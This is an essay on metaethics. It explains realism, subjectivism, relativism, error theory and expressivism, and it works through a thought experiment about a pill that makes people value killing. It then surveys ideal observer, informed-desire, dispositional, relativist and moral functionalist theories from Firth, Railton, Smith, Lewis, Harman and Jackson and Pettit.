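# Morality as a computed property of human values: realism, relativism and the possibility of arbitrary goals

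## What it would mean for rightness to be a fact about us

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what people are doing when they make moral judgments, what "right" and "wrong" mean, whether any moral claim is true, what would make it true and how anyone could find out. Two people can agree that slavery is wrong, and even agree on the reasons, but disagree about whether its wrongness is a feature of the world, a custom, a divine command or a feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* recounts an early version of this dispute in Plato's *Republic*, where Thrasymachus calls justice an invention of the powerful for exploiting everyone else, Glaucon calls it a bargain that people strike for the sake of peace, and Socrates denies that people invented it.

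Some philosophers have tried to take something from both sides of that dispute. They hold that morality has its source in human minds, but that no change of mind would alter whether a moral judgment is true or mistaken. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, defended a particularly bold version in 2008, arguing that "right" names one enormously complicated function that human brains compute but nobody can write out.

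Suppose everyone took a pill that made them want to kill, and made killing seem as good as kindness seems now. Most people would probably say that killing would still not be right. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI, lists this answer among the intuitions people have before adopting any theory. Someone deciding whether to take the pill should not reason that the murders to come will be all right because the pill will make them seem so. The article cites no survey, so its claim depends on readers sharing the intuition.

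Yet many people who answer no also think morality comes from us. Physicists have found no wrongness in the knife or the wound, and we have a fair idea of how evolution and upbringing gave people their moral feelings. If morality comes from our minds, and the pill changes every mind, what would still make killing wrong?

In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Tom McCabe imagined a world in which some outside power had made everyone, including the victims, like murder. Most moral codes give some weight to whether a victim is willing, so this change alters a fact that morality already treats as relevant. The case is clearer if a pill changes only what people want to do to others, and the victims still want to live. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky has one person take the pill and uses the case to argue that "right" names a single fixed computation.

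### Five accounts of "slavery is wrong"

Moral realists hold that "slavery is wrong" is true and that its truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. On their view, slavery was wrong even in societies where nobody objected to it, and it would still be wrong if everyone came to approve of it. Realists disagree about whether this is the kind of fact that science studies, as naturalists believe, or a different kind, as non-naturalists believe.

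Subjectivists hold that a moral sentence reports an attitude. In the simplest version, the attitude is the speaker's own, so "Slavery is wrong" means roughly "I disapprove of slavery" and is true whenever the speaker disapproves. The awkward result is that a slaveholder who sincerely replies "No, it isn't" also speaks truly and does not contradict the first speaker.

Moral relativists hold that the sentence is true or false only by the standards of some person or group. On their view, it is true by the standards of present-day Norway and false by those of ancient Sparta, and there is no further standard for ranking the two. A relativist need not treat the sentence as a report of feelings. If a Spartan who privately loathed slavery condemned it, he would still be saying something false by Spartan standards.

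Error theorists agree with realists that the sentence is meant to describe the world, but they think it fails to, because nothing has the property that "wrong" is supposed to name. According to PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, the view's most prominent twentieth-century defence is J. L. Mackie's 1977 work, and Richard Joyce's 2001 work is a more detailed one. Error theory doesn't commit anyone to favouring slavery, because on this view "Slavery is morally permissible" fails for the same reason.

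Expressivists deny that "slavery is wrong" describes anything, at least in the way that "slavery is profitable" does. They think someone who says it is voicing opposition to slavery, and usually pressing others to oppose it too. The best-known difficulty for this view is that a person can assert sentences such as "If slavery is wrong, then living off its profits is wrong" without voicing opposition to anything.

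The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides the rivals of realism into noncognitivism, which includes expressivism; error theory; and non-objectivism, the view that moral facts exist but depend on minds. An older edition of the entry warns against confusing non-objectivism with relativism. If rightness depended on the reactions of one ideally informed observer, it would depend on a mind but be the same for every speaker and society.

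A realist says that killing would still be wrong if the pill made everyone like it. A subjectivist can say the same, provided that she is judging by her present attitude, since she now disapproves of killing even in a world where everyone likes it. An expressivist can voice opposition to the same imagined killings. But if someone who has taken the pill says "Killing is right", simple subjectivism implies that this person also speaks truly, and that there is no further question of which speaker is right. A theory can therefore deny that the pill would make killing right without showing that the people who took it are mistaken.

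### Three things that "objective" can mean

Arguments about whether morality is objective often stall because "objective" has at least three meanings, and a view can treat morality as objective in one sense but not in the others.

People sometimes call a claim objective if it is either true or false, like "the Dodgers won" and unlike "Hooray for the Dodgers." Philosophers call such claims truth-apt, and cognitivism is the view that moral claims are truth-apt. This is a weak condition, since even an error theorist, who thinks all moral statements are false, counts as a cognitivist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* points out.

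In a stronger sense, the word applies only to what is *stance-independent*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) defines a stance-independent fact as one that does not depend on any agent's beliefs or attitudes. Mars has two moons whatever anyone thinks, whereas putting your elbows on the table is rude in some places only because people there mind. The definition can't be applied too literally in ethics, because attitudes often help make an act wrong. Insulting someone, for example, is wrong partly because of how the person feels about it. A realist can accept this, but denies that the wrongness depends on whether the victim or anyone else judges the act to be wrong.

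The most demanding use of the word covers only what is *binding on every rational being*. A moral claim that was binding in this sense would give any creature able to reason a reason to act, whatever it wanted, and a creature that ignored the claim would be reasoning badly. A fact can be stance-independent without being binding in this way. The number of moons Mars has doesn't require anyone to do anything, and a moral fact might be just as independent of us and still give some perfectly rational villain no reason to care. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition have argued that moral requirements arise from the standpoint that any rational agent must take up in deciding what to do. On this view, the requirements bind all rational agents but are not stance-independent, because their source is agency and not a realm of independent facts.

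On Arbital's theory, rightness is the output of a certain logical function. The theory holds that moral statements have truth-values and that there is a fact of the matter about how right something is, but not that a valid moral argument must be able to persuade every agent. An imaginary agent that wants only to make paperclips could follow every moral argument, commit no error of fact or logic, and go on making paperclips. Arbital uses "moral realism" for the claim that there is a fact of the matter, without requiring that the fact be stance-independent, so it counts as realist some views that the encyclopedia's definition might exclude. Failing to persuade an agent also doesn't show that the agent has no reason to change. A philosopher could insist that the paperclip-maker has excellent reasons to stop and fails to recognize them, but would then have to explain what that failure consists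 in.

### Older puzzles about where rightness comes from

An argument in Plato's *Euthyphro* applies to any attempt to base morality on somebody's will. Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The later form of the question is about God's commands. If God commands acts because they are right, then they were already right, and his command does not explain why. If acts are right only because God commands them, he might have commanded cruelty, and it is hard to see why his commands carry any authority. The power to punish does not give them authority, since a tyrant has that power too, and having created someone does not obviously confer absolute control over them. Leibniz added that if things are good merely by God's will, there is nothing left to praise him for (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes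 to Metaethics*).

With human beings in God's place, the Euthyphro dilemma becomes the pill case. Either we value kindness because it is right, in which case its rightness has some source other than our valuing it, or kindness is right because we value it, in which case a pill that changed our values would seem to change what is right. Anyone who wants to hold that morality comes from us and that the pill would not change what is right needs a third option.

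A different kind of difficulty goes back to David Hume, who observed that an "ought" does not follow from an "is". The fact that a man is in pain does not entail that something bad is happening unless one also assumes that pain is bad. In 1903 the English philosopher G. E. Moore turned a related thought into a test for definitions of "good", now known as the open question argument. Suppose "good" means "pleasant". Then asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be as empty as asking whether a pleasant thing is pleasant. But a person who understands both words can sensibly ask whether a pleasant thing is good. So thinking a thing good is not the same as thinking it pleasant, and Moore concluded that goodness and pleasantness are different properties. He held that the meanings of the words could not settle whether all pleasant things are good, though he did not deny that they might turn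 out to be.

One of the definitions Moore attacked in this way identified the good with what one desires to desire, which already comes close to the theories that locate rightness in human psychology. Someone can grant that all human beings desire to desire a thing and still ask whether it is good. The pill case makes that question vivid.

Moore's argument persuaded most of his contemporaries, but its last step has a gap. Expressivists replied that the question stays open because "good" does not ascribe a property, so no description could close it. Others replied that two different thoughts can be about the same property. For example, someone who understood both "water" and "H2O" could still have wondered whether water was H2O, even though they are the same substance. Anyone who thinks that rightness is identical with some natural property, and that this identity is a discovery, can give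 this second reply. Someone who thinks the identity holds by virtue of meaning must also claim that an analysis can be correct without being obvious, perhaps because the meaning of "right" is far too complicated for its users to grasp in full.

Nearly everyone in these debates accepts that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If two farms are alike in who works there, under what threats, with what suffering and by whose consent, they cannot differ in whether they wrong their workers. Philosophers say that the moral *supervenes* on the non-moral. The dependence runs only one way, since acts as different as perjury and poisoning can both be wrong. Non-naturalists have some trouble explaining supervenience. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, traces the difficulty to their view that moral properties are distinct from natural ones, which makes it hard to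 explain why moral properties never vary unless natural ones do. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who define moral words by their role in common morality, made supervenience a premise in their argument for naturalism.

Supervenience alone does not decide the pill case. It requires moral differences to have some non-moral basis but does not specify which. The world after the pill differs from ours in what people want, which is a non-moral difference, so the principle allows rightness to differ too.

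### What the pill changes in a person

*The Meaning of Right* gives a chain of reasons for pressing a button. The button pulls a string, which throws a switch, which stops a train before it reaches a child on the tracks, so the child lives. Each step is valuable because of the next. If someone then asks why the child should live, one can mention the useful things the child may grow up to do, but the same question applies to those things. Eventually the chain reaches a *terminal value*, something valued for itself and not for what it leads to. The earlier links have only *instrumental* value.

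A pill could make people want to kill by changing either their factual beliefs or their terminal values. It might make them falsely believe that the dead wake up in paradise. Their terminal values would be intact, and learning the truth about death would restore their old behaviour. This case poses no problem for any metaethical theory, because these people are mistaken about an ordinary fact. A harder case is a pill that makes killing a terminal value and leaves every factual belief unchanged. No evidence about consequences would then change their minds, and if they are in error, the error must be moral.

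Whether they make a moral error at all depends partly on how judgment and motive are connected. *Motivational internalism* is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Internalists point out how odd it is to say "I know that I ought to help, and that leaves me completely cold". Externalists reply that such people exist, or could, and that someone may see clearly that an act is wrong and not mind. This thesis concerns a person's own judgments, so it differs from what Arbital calls moral internalism, the idea that a valid moral argument should be able to persuade anybody.

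An externalist can say that after taking the pill, people still know that killing is wrong, or could work it out, but kill anyway because something other than morality now moves them. A strict internalist cannot say this of people who no longer feel any reluctance to kill. On her view, they no longer judge killing to be wrong, and they have come either to believe a moral falsehood or to use the word "right" for something else. Deciding between these two descriptions requires a way to tell what a moral word is about.

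### Functions of one place and of two

Logicians and programmers use the word "function" for anything that takes inputs and returns an output. In *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008) Yudkowsky illustrates the point with old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a human woman. Fred, the artist, assumes that the monster must find her attractive, because he thinks of attractiveness as belonging to her alone. He has taken a function with two inputs for a function with one:

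- two-place: attractiveness(admirer, thing admired) → a number
- one-place: attractiveness(thing admired) → a number

One way to correct Fred is to make the admirer an input again. Another is to keep a one-place function but specify which one. Call the rule Fred's brain uses to score people F, and the monster's rule M. The woman scores 5 on F and 0.01 on M, while a slime mould scores 3 on M. Fred and the monster can agree on all these scores. It is a fact about Fred that he uses F, but F itself doesn't refer to him, so if he lost interest in women tomorrow, her score on F would still be 5. The two-place and one-place descriptions are connected by what programmers call currying, in which giving a two-place function only its first input produces a one-place function. For example, addition takes two numbers, but giving it only a 2 produces the function "add two", which takes one.

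"Right" can be read as a two-place or a one-place function. The two-place function takes a judge as well as an act, so killing is right for a judge who has taken the pill. The one-place function has a fixed standard, so it gives the same answer about killing whoever is asking, whether or not they have taken the pill. This is the wanted answer to the pill case, but it is easy to get, because any taste can be fixed as a one-place function, including Fred's taste in women or a murderer's taste in victims. If each speaker's "right" stands for that speaker's own function, the result looks much like relativism in different notation.

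### What fixes a word's reference and what the word is about

The American philosopher Saul Kripke introduced the term *rigid designation* for the way some words pick out the same thing when we describe any possible situation, including situations in which people use the word differently. The name "George Washington" is an example. A teacher may introduce it by telling a class that Washington was the first president of the United States, but the name refers to the man, not the office. If he had remained a surveyor all his life, somebody else would have been the first president, and that person would not have been George Washington. "The first president" is not rigid, because it picks out whoever holds the office first in the situation described.

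"Water" seems to behave like the name. People attached the word to the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers and rain, and that liquid turned out to be H2O. Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes the same but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Yudkowsky suggests that the argument over whether XYZ is water confuses two possible meanings of the word. "Water" could mean a rule that takes in a world and returns whatever liquid fills the role of water there, which would be H2O here and XYZ on Twin Earth. Or it could mean what that rule returned when applied to *our* world, in which case Twin Earth has no water. On this second, rigid reading, the liquid's look and taste fixed what the word refers to, but the word is about H2O. Changing how people use the word would not change the substance either, so petrol would still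 be unsafe to drink if everyone began calling it "water" tomorrow.

The same distinction offers a third answer to the *Euthyphro* dilemma. Suppose human attitudes fix what "right" refers to, much as the look of rivers fixed what "water" refers to, but the word refers to something other than those attitudes: people surviving, being happy, being treated fairly, and much else. Then morality comes from us in the sense that a species with other attitudes would have used its word for another property. Killing is still wrong after the pill, because the pill changes people's attitudes, and perhaps their vocabulary, but not whether killing leaves people alive and fairly treated.

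This move raises two doubts. First, chemists found a single substance underlying water's appearances, but human moral attitudes conflict, both between people and within them, and may not point to any one thing. Second, the people who have taken the pill can make the same move. Their attitudes fix the reference of their word "right" to a property that killing has, so they can say with equal truth that killing would still be "right" in their sense even if an antidote made everyone gentle again. Rigid designation explains how both communities can speak truly, but it gives no reason, binding on every rational being, to care about the property our word picks out rather than the one theirs does.

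## 1952 to 1994: right as what an ideally informed person would want

People often want things because they are ignorant, hurried or unable to picture what they are asking for. A philosopher who thinks that morality comes from human minds can therefore base what is right on what people would want without those defects, rather than on whatever they happen to want. Philosophers call this imagined improvement of a person's information, reasoning or imagination *idealisation*. Yudkowsky later rejected "what I would do if fully informed" as a definition of "right", but his own account is closely related to the theories that rely on idealisation.

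Idealisation easily handles the pill that works through a false belief about death. The pill that makes killing a terminal value is harder, because it leaves no false belief to correct. To show that the people who take it are mistaken, a theory has to appeal to something besides information.

### An observer who knows everything and favours nobody

Philosophers have found versions of the idea in both David Hume and Adam Smith, as Jason Kawall notes, but perhaps the best-known explicit defence is Roderick Firth's 1952 paper "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". Firth proposed that "this act is right" means, roughly, that any ideal observer would react to the act in a certain favourable way. No such observer has to exist. The claim is hypothetical, like the claim that a glass would break if someone dropped it. Firth gave the observer six traits:

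- It is omniscient about non-moral facts. A summary of the theory from EPFL, a Swiss university, explains the restriction: an observer who also knew the moral facts would make the definition circular.
- It is omnipercipient, which means that it can imagine all these facts at once, as vividly as if it were perceiving them. A person can know that a famine will kill ten thousand people and feel almost nothing.
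- It is disinterested. It may care about suffering, but not about the suffering of its own family or nation in particular.
- It is dispassionate, so it feels no jealousy, personal hatred or other emotion aimed at one individual as such.
- It is consistent, and reacts to the same act in the same way whenever it considers it.
- In every other respect it is normal.

Firth arrived at these traits by looking at how people correct one another's moral judgments. We discount a judge who has not heard the evidence, who is the defendant's cousin, or who gave the opposite verdict yesterday in an identical case. The ideal observer is a judge with no faults of this kind.

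Because the definition mentions no particular speaker or society, it avoids simple subjectivism's awkward result that both sides of a moral disagreement can be right. A slaveholder and an abolitionist who disagree about slavery are making incompatible claims about the same hypothetical observers, so at least one of them is wrong. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on this ground.

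Richard Brandt, who was sympathetic to the approach, objected in 1955 that two ideal observers might react differently to the same act. Firth's traits remove ignorance and partiality but leave the other effects of upbringing on a person's feelings. From his fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona, Brandt reported that many of them saw little wrong in children's rough games with captured birds, which often killed the birds. He looked for a factual belief that would explain why their reaction differed from his, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, and found none. If he was right, he and these Hopi could all become omniscient and still disagree about the games.

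This is serious because Firth's definition refers to "any" ideal observer, so an act is right only if every ideal observer would approve of it, and wrong only if every one would disapprove. If they disagree about the birds, the games are neither right nor wrong, and if they disagree about everything, nothing is right or wrong. Firth's defenders could relativise the definition, so that an act is right for the Hopi if ideal observers with a Hopi upbringing would approve, but that gives up the absolutism in his title. They could also add traits until the observers agree. A benevolent observer would presumably dislike the games, but someone who adds benevolence for that reason has used a moral opinion to define the observer who is supposed to test moral opinions. Brandt himself kept a version of the method in his 1959 book *Ethical Theory*, where he used informed and impartial attitudes mainly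 as a standard for telling which moral judgments are correct, and not as an account of what moral words mean.

The harder pill is a problem for Firth because of the same gap in his definition. His observer is normal in every respect that the other five traits leave open, and after the pill a normal human being likes killing. An impartial observer who likes killing might approve of it in general without favouring any particular killer. Firth could reply that "normal" means normal for human beings as they are now. That gives the answer most people want, but the answer then depends on our present psychology rather than on the observer's knowledge and impartiality.

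### What you would want for yourself if you knew more

An ideal observer has to judge on behalf of everyone. Peter Railton's 1986 paper "Moral Realism" began instead with the good of a single person.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk, a familiar comfort from home. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, whereas plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind, circumstances and history, and makes no errors of reasoning. If Lonnie-Plus were about to be in Lonnie's position, he would want himself to want clear fluids. So clear fluids are good for Lonnie and milk is not. This is true because of the state of Lonnie's body and his ends, whether or not anyone knows about them.

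Railton asks what the informed self would want the uninformed self to want, rather than just what the informed self would want. This matters because the two selves need different things. Lonnie would benefit from a phrase book and a doctor, but Lonnie-Plus already knows the language and the diagnosis. Michael Smith later made a similar point with a case from Gary Watson, in which a man who has just lost a humiliating game of squash feels like hitting his opponent with the racket. A perfectly calm version of him would walk over and shake hands. The real man should leave the court, because he may hit his opponent if he gets close enough to shake hands.

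Railton defined moral rightness from what he called a social point of view, rather than the standpoint of one person. Roughly, an arrangement is morally right if people would approve of it when they were fully and vividly informed and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. The interests that count are the ones the Lonnie test picks out, so craving milk does not give Lonnie a moral claim to it. Railton also thought that this kind of rightness could explain historical events. When a society disregards the interests of a large group, people in that group have cause for discontent, and their discontent puts some pressure on the arrangement even if nobody has yet called it unjust, though he did not claim that the pressure always succeeds in changing it.

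This lets Railton explain why killing stays wrong after the pill, provided the victims still want to live. Their interests count equally with the killers', and they stand to lose far more. But the killers' new desires also count, so a single killing could be right under his formula if enough people craved it badly enough. Railton's account shares this difficulty with utilitarianism.

The requirement to count everyone equally does not come from information either. I can know everything about a stranger's toothache and still mind my own more. Railton thought that equal counting was part of what people mean by judging something morally. He accepted the consequence that someone who cared nothing for others might fully understand what was right and have no reason to do it, which many philosophers find troubling.

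### Beliefs that move people

Smith thought that philosophers who cut morality loose from motivation in this way were making a serious mistake. He opened a 1989 symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value*, by Smith, Lewis and Johnston, with three propositions that are each plausible but seem to be inconsistent:

1. Moral judgments express beliefs.
2. There is some necessary connection between judging an act right and having a motive to do it, though other motives may outweigh it.
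3. Motives consist partly of desires.

Together these propositions imply that certain beliefs necessarily bring desires with them, but believing something and wanting something are different states of mind. Expressivists avoid this conflict by rejecting the first proposition. Smith lists Railton and Philippa Foot among those who reject the second, and John McDowell among those who reject the third.

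Foot's case against the second proposition begins by comparing two uses of "should". We tell a man who wants to go home that he should catch the noon train, and we withdraw the advice if he stops wanting to go home. We do not withdraw "you shouldn't be cruel" when a cruel man tells us, truthfully, that kindness would serve none of his desires. Kant concluded that morality is a requirement of reason. Foot pointed out that the rules of etiquette also apply to people whatever they want. A man who answers a third-person letter in the first person has done what he shouldn't, but nobody thinks this shows him to be irrational. She asked what makes moral rules any different.

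Smith's answer draws on deliberation, in which people judge whether an option is desirable in order to decide whether to choose it. If someone could judge an option desirable and coherently add "but so what?", it is hard to see what further judgment could get her to act. He allows that the connection between judgment and motive sometimes fails, since a depressed or exhausted person may see all the good she could do and have no desire to do it. So he claims that whoever judges an act desirable either has some motive to do it or is irrational. This does not yet answer Foot, because moral judgments might be more like judgments of etiquette than like judgments of desirability. Smith therefore also argues that our reasons for holding moral beliefs are reasons for being moved by them.

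A *dispositional theory* seems to let us keep all three propositions. It analyses "this act is right" as a claim about what we would desire under suitable conditions. A person can believe this claim truly or falsely, and because the belief is about her own desires, she would be at odds with herself if she lacked the desire. As Smith notes, the theory does not guarantee that any moral belief is true. A philosopher could accept the analysis and still be an error theorist if there turned out to be nothing we would all desire.

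### Desiring to desire

David Lewis's contribution to the symposium, reprinted as *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), is about value in general. Lewis defines something of the appropriate kind as a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. The definition is incomplete without an account of what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. A thoughtful drug addict may desire his next dose intensely but wish he did not, and so he does not value it. The ideal conditions for judging whether something is a value are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To find out whether a life of solitude is a value, a person should imagine as completely as she can what it would be like, and then see whether she wants to want it. This requires much less than Firth's omniscience, and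 people already do it imperfectly when they read novels or spend a month trying something out.

Moore had aimed his open question argument at this definition. Smith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that a correct analysis may still seem open to question because mastering a concept is a kind of know-how, while an analysis is knowledge *about* that know-how. Similarly, people who speak grammatically can be surprised by the rules of their own grammar.

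Lewis also argued that his theory explains why people investigating what is valuable ignore the possibility that the real values differ from whatever they are disposed to value. On his theory, there is no such possibility. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, doubts that people ignore it. Someone may care a lot about keeping her surroundings spotless and still wonder whether spotlessness is worth much. Lewis had anticipated examples like this and asked for a detailed story in which something specific is a value although we are not disposed to value it. Svavarsdóttir replies with a theological story and concludes that Lewis has not captured the ordinary concept of value, though his definition might still be a good proposal for reforming it. I think the tidy person is the weaker of her two cases, because the tidy person's doubt could easily be a sign that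 she does not desire to desire spotlessness.

The word "we" causes more trouble. If it covers all of humanity, something is a value only if everyone would be disposed to value it. If people's dispositions differ widely, there might be no values at all. If "we" means only the speaker and people like her, there will be plenty of values, but one group's values need not be another's, and some disputes between groups will have no answer. One could also speak of values without qualification if human dispositions turn out to agree, and of values for particular groups if they do not. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, places Lewis nearer to the speaker-relative reading. He takes Lewis to hold, in broad outline, that what a person correctly calls good or right depends on that person's attitudes, and cites Lewis's own description of his view as "subjectivism with bells and whistles".

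Lewis imagines that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. If "value" means whatever people are disposed to value in the situation described, seasickness would then have been a value. The obvious repair is to make the word rigid, so that it refers to what we are *actually* disposed to value. On that reading, seasickness would have been worthless even if everyone had longed for it, just as killing after the pill is still not right.

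Lewis doubted that making the word "values" rigid removes the worry. People are troubled that our dispositions might so easily have been otherwise, and that nothing about the things we value guarantees that we would value them. Rigidity changes neither fact and only prevents us from stating the worry as "other things would have been values". The seasickness-lovers could make their own word rigid too, as could people who have taken the pill. In summarising the theory, Lewis grants that it does not quite make values vary with our dispositions, but adds that "it comes too close for comfort". He thought J. L. Mackie was right, strictly speaking, that genuine values would have to meet an impossible condition, but that, loosely speaking, the things we are disposed to value come near enough to deserve the name.

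A theory of value also does not fully settle which acts are right. Lewis rejected consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on the value of its outcomes, as an account of everyday ethics. He thought that loyalty, honour and particular affections matter in their own right, so he seems to have held that a person may do right while producing less good than she could have. Nolan points out that subjectivists naturally explain moral motivation as the pursuit of what one values. This does not explain why someone would keep to a moral constraint that serves no value she is pursuing.

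### Smith's demand that everyone converge

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith read "we" as widely as possible, to mean all fully rational agents. On his account, "there is a reason to help a stranger" means that all such agents would want themselves to help in those circumstances. A fully rational agent has no relevant false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes working one's desires into a coherent and unified whole, much as a scientist revises separate hypotheses until they fit under a general theory. Someone who wants to relieve the pain of her neighbours but not that of foreigners may find that no principle she can accept supports this distinction, and stop making it. Moral rightness is then a matter of what fully rational agents would want in the area that morality deals with.

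Smith thought that this requirement was part of the concept of a reason. When two people argue about whether there is a reason to help strangers, they expect a good argument to move both of them, and do not behave as though each were describing only their own reasons.

Smith says that if fully rational agents would not converge in their desires, there are no normative reasons of the kind we suppose there are, and no moral facts. In that case he would accept error theory rather than separate moral truths for separate groups.

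Smith was hopeful that people's desires would converge if they were fully informed and reasoned well. People have come to agree that slavery is wrong, largely through argument, and he suspected that many remaining disagreements persist because one side refuses to reflect or defers to an authority. But human agreement could come from shared biology or the influence of powerful societies, and neither would show that reason requires it. (Whether people would agree after full reflection has since become a question for experiment as well as argument.) Smith's claim also applies to beings other than humans. Suppose that one person who took the pill was fully informed, deliberated faultlessly and had perfectly coherent desires, chief among them the desire to kill. A defender of Firth's theory could exclude him as abnormal, but on Smith's theory the mere possibility of such a person would mean that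 killing isn't wrong for anybody.

### Harman's implicit agreement

Gilbert Harman had accepted relativism two decades earlier, in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975). He also thought that a person's reasons must be able to move her, but concluded instead that certain moral judgments do not apply to someone if a consideration could not move her even after she had reasoned well.

Harman called these *inner judgments*. They include claims that someone ought or ought not to have done something, and that it was wrong *of him* to do it. Harman's example is a contented employee of a firm of professional killers who was raised to honour his colleagues and despise everyone else, and is now assigned to murder a bank manager. We can call the killer an enemy and his work monstrous. But Harman thought it would be a misuse of language to say that the killer ought not to do it, because he has no reason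 to refrain and would not acquire one by thinking harder. For the same reason, Harman found it strange to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the murder of the Jews, although we can certainly say that Hitler was evil.

The logic of "ought" on this view requires more inputs than the two-place "right" described earlier. Harman gives it four:

ought(agent, type of act, considerations, motivating attitudes)

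The judgment is true if, given those considerations and attitudes, the agent has most reason to do the act. In a moral judgment, the attitudes are intentions to keep to an agreement, on the understanding that others intend to keep to it too. The agreement is implicit, and people reach it by mutual adjustment and bargaining.

Harman's evidence for the bargain is that common morality makes the duty not to harm others much stricter than the duty to help them. If people of very different wealth and strength had to settle on terms, everybody would gain from a ban on harming one another. The rich and strong would gain much less from a strict duty of mutual aid, since they would do most of the helping. A compromise would contain a strong rule against harm and a weak rule about help, which is roughly what we find. This explanation is ingenious, but a consequentialist might instead explain the difference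 by saying that a strict duty to help would be too demanding to enforce.

The evidence about "ought" is less convincing. "Hitler ought not to have done it" may sound odd only because it is such an understatement, as it would be to call the Somme unpleasant. And many people will say that the hired killer ought not to shoot the bank manager, even though they know that nothing they say will persuade him. If they are speaking correctly, the judgment does not depend on his attitudes. Harman's position on the pill follows from his theory. Our inner judgments no longer apply to people who have lost every intention to refrain from killing, though we may still fear them, fight them and call them evil.

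### Whether one mind could hold it all

Theories of idealised desire assume that a fully informed standpoint is possible. David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), and Connie Rosati, in a 1995 paper on the same theories, argued that it may not be possible.

When someone is choosing between very different lives, her idealised self has to learn about each one. Sobel first considered the proposal that she might do so from accurate reports. But a report leaves out what a life is like to live, which often decides whether one would want it. So the idealised self apparently has to experience each life. If she lives them in turn and remembers them all, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. The experience of an Amish farmer who has never known another life depends partly on that ignorance, so someone who remembers ten years in Manhattan cannot have it.

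A possible remedy is to erase her memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that she would then be fit to judge. She would suddenly have to absorb thousands of lives, lived with different and often contradictory values, and nothing guarantees that she would end up with one settled set of preferences. She might also look down on her ordinary self. We would not want to go on living after a severe enough brain injury, and a being who had experienced everything might feel the same about returning to a life as limited as ours. If she therefore preferred that we die, her preference would be a poor guide to our good. This difficulty applies directly to Railton's account, in which Lonnie-Plus's wishes for Lonnie determine what is good for Lonnie.

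Rosati focused on the person who has the experiences. What it is like to speak to a crowd depends on whether the speaker is shy, and what it is like to win depends on whether she is competitive. Nobody can be both shy and bold in the way needed to know both kinds of experience first-hand. If the idealised self keeps some of her temperament, she cannot have all the information, but if we remove it to make room for every experience, she has no point of view from which to prefer anything. Rosati also questioned the idealised self's authority, since I might have no reason to follow the wishes of someone whom information had changed so much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her wider complaint against moral naturalism is that it cannot adequately account for the role that *ideals of the person* play in moral thought.

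Defenders can require the idealised self to know less. Lonnie needs to know some physiology, but he does not need to know what very different lives are like, and most choices are between a few options that differ in limited ways. A separate, modestly informed self could make each comparison. But the resulting preferences may be inconsistent. The self who knows lives A and B may prefer A, the one who knows B and C may prefer B, and the one who knows A and C may prefer C. The theory then does not determine which life is best. Lewis's version is less vulnerable than Railton's because it requires imaginative acquaintance only with the thing under consideration, not a verdict on everything at once, though it still needs comparisons when values conflict.

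Another reply treats full information as a limit that people can approach but never reach, like the frictionless surface in a physics problem. The comparison works only if more information reliably brings a person closer to some definite set of preferences. Sobel's and Rosati's cases suggest that two people, or the same person learning things in two different orders, could become steadily better informed while their preferences moved further apart.

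Rosati later proposed that an idealisation has authority over a person only if she would accept it, on reflection, as a good way of settling what to care about. This answers the complaint that my improved self may be a stranger to me. But it also makes what counts as an improvement depend partly on my present attitudes, and the same is true for people who have taken the pill. They could reject any course of reflection that might make them gentle, for much the same reason that we would refuse the pill.

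## 1991 to 2023: moral words defined by their role in common morality

In the 1990s Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argued that moral words get their meaning from the moral opinions that ordinary people already share. They called this view *moral functionalism*. It starts from those shared opinions, whereas theories of idealised desire start with a person and improve her until her wants can serve as a standard. Jackson developed the view in his 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*, and Jackson and Pettit (2023) restated it in *Moral Functionalism*.

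They took the idea from a theory about words for mental states. People learn the word "pain" by learning that injuries cause pain, that people in pain want it to stop, and that they wince and cry out. On this theory, "pain" means whatever state has those causes and effects, and scientists can find out which state of the brain that is. Jackson and Pettit treat "right" in the same way. They call the shared body of moral opinion *folk morality*, and divide it into three kinds of clause:

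- *Input clauses* go from non-moral descriptions to moral ones. Killing is typically wrong, and telling the truth is very often what one ought to do.
- *Internal role clauses* connect moral matters with one another. For example, whatever is morally best is at least permissible.
- *Output clauses* connect moral beliefs with conduct. People who come to believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

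People disagree about particular clauses. Some philosophers think we ought to always do what is best, and others think this sometimes demands too much, but both sides are proposing internal role clauses. Motivational internalists and externalists disagree about how strong the output clauses are.

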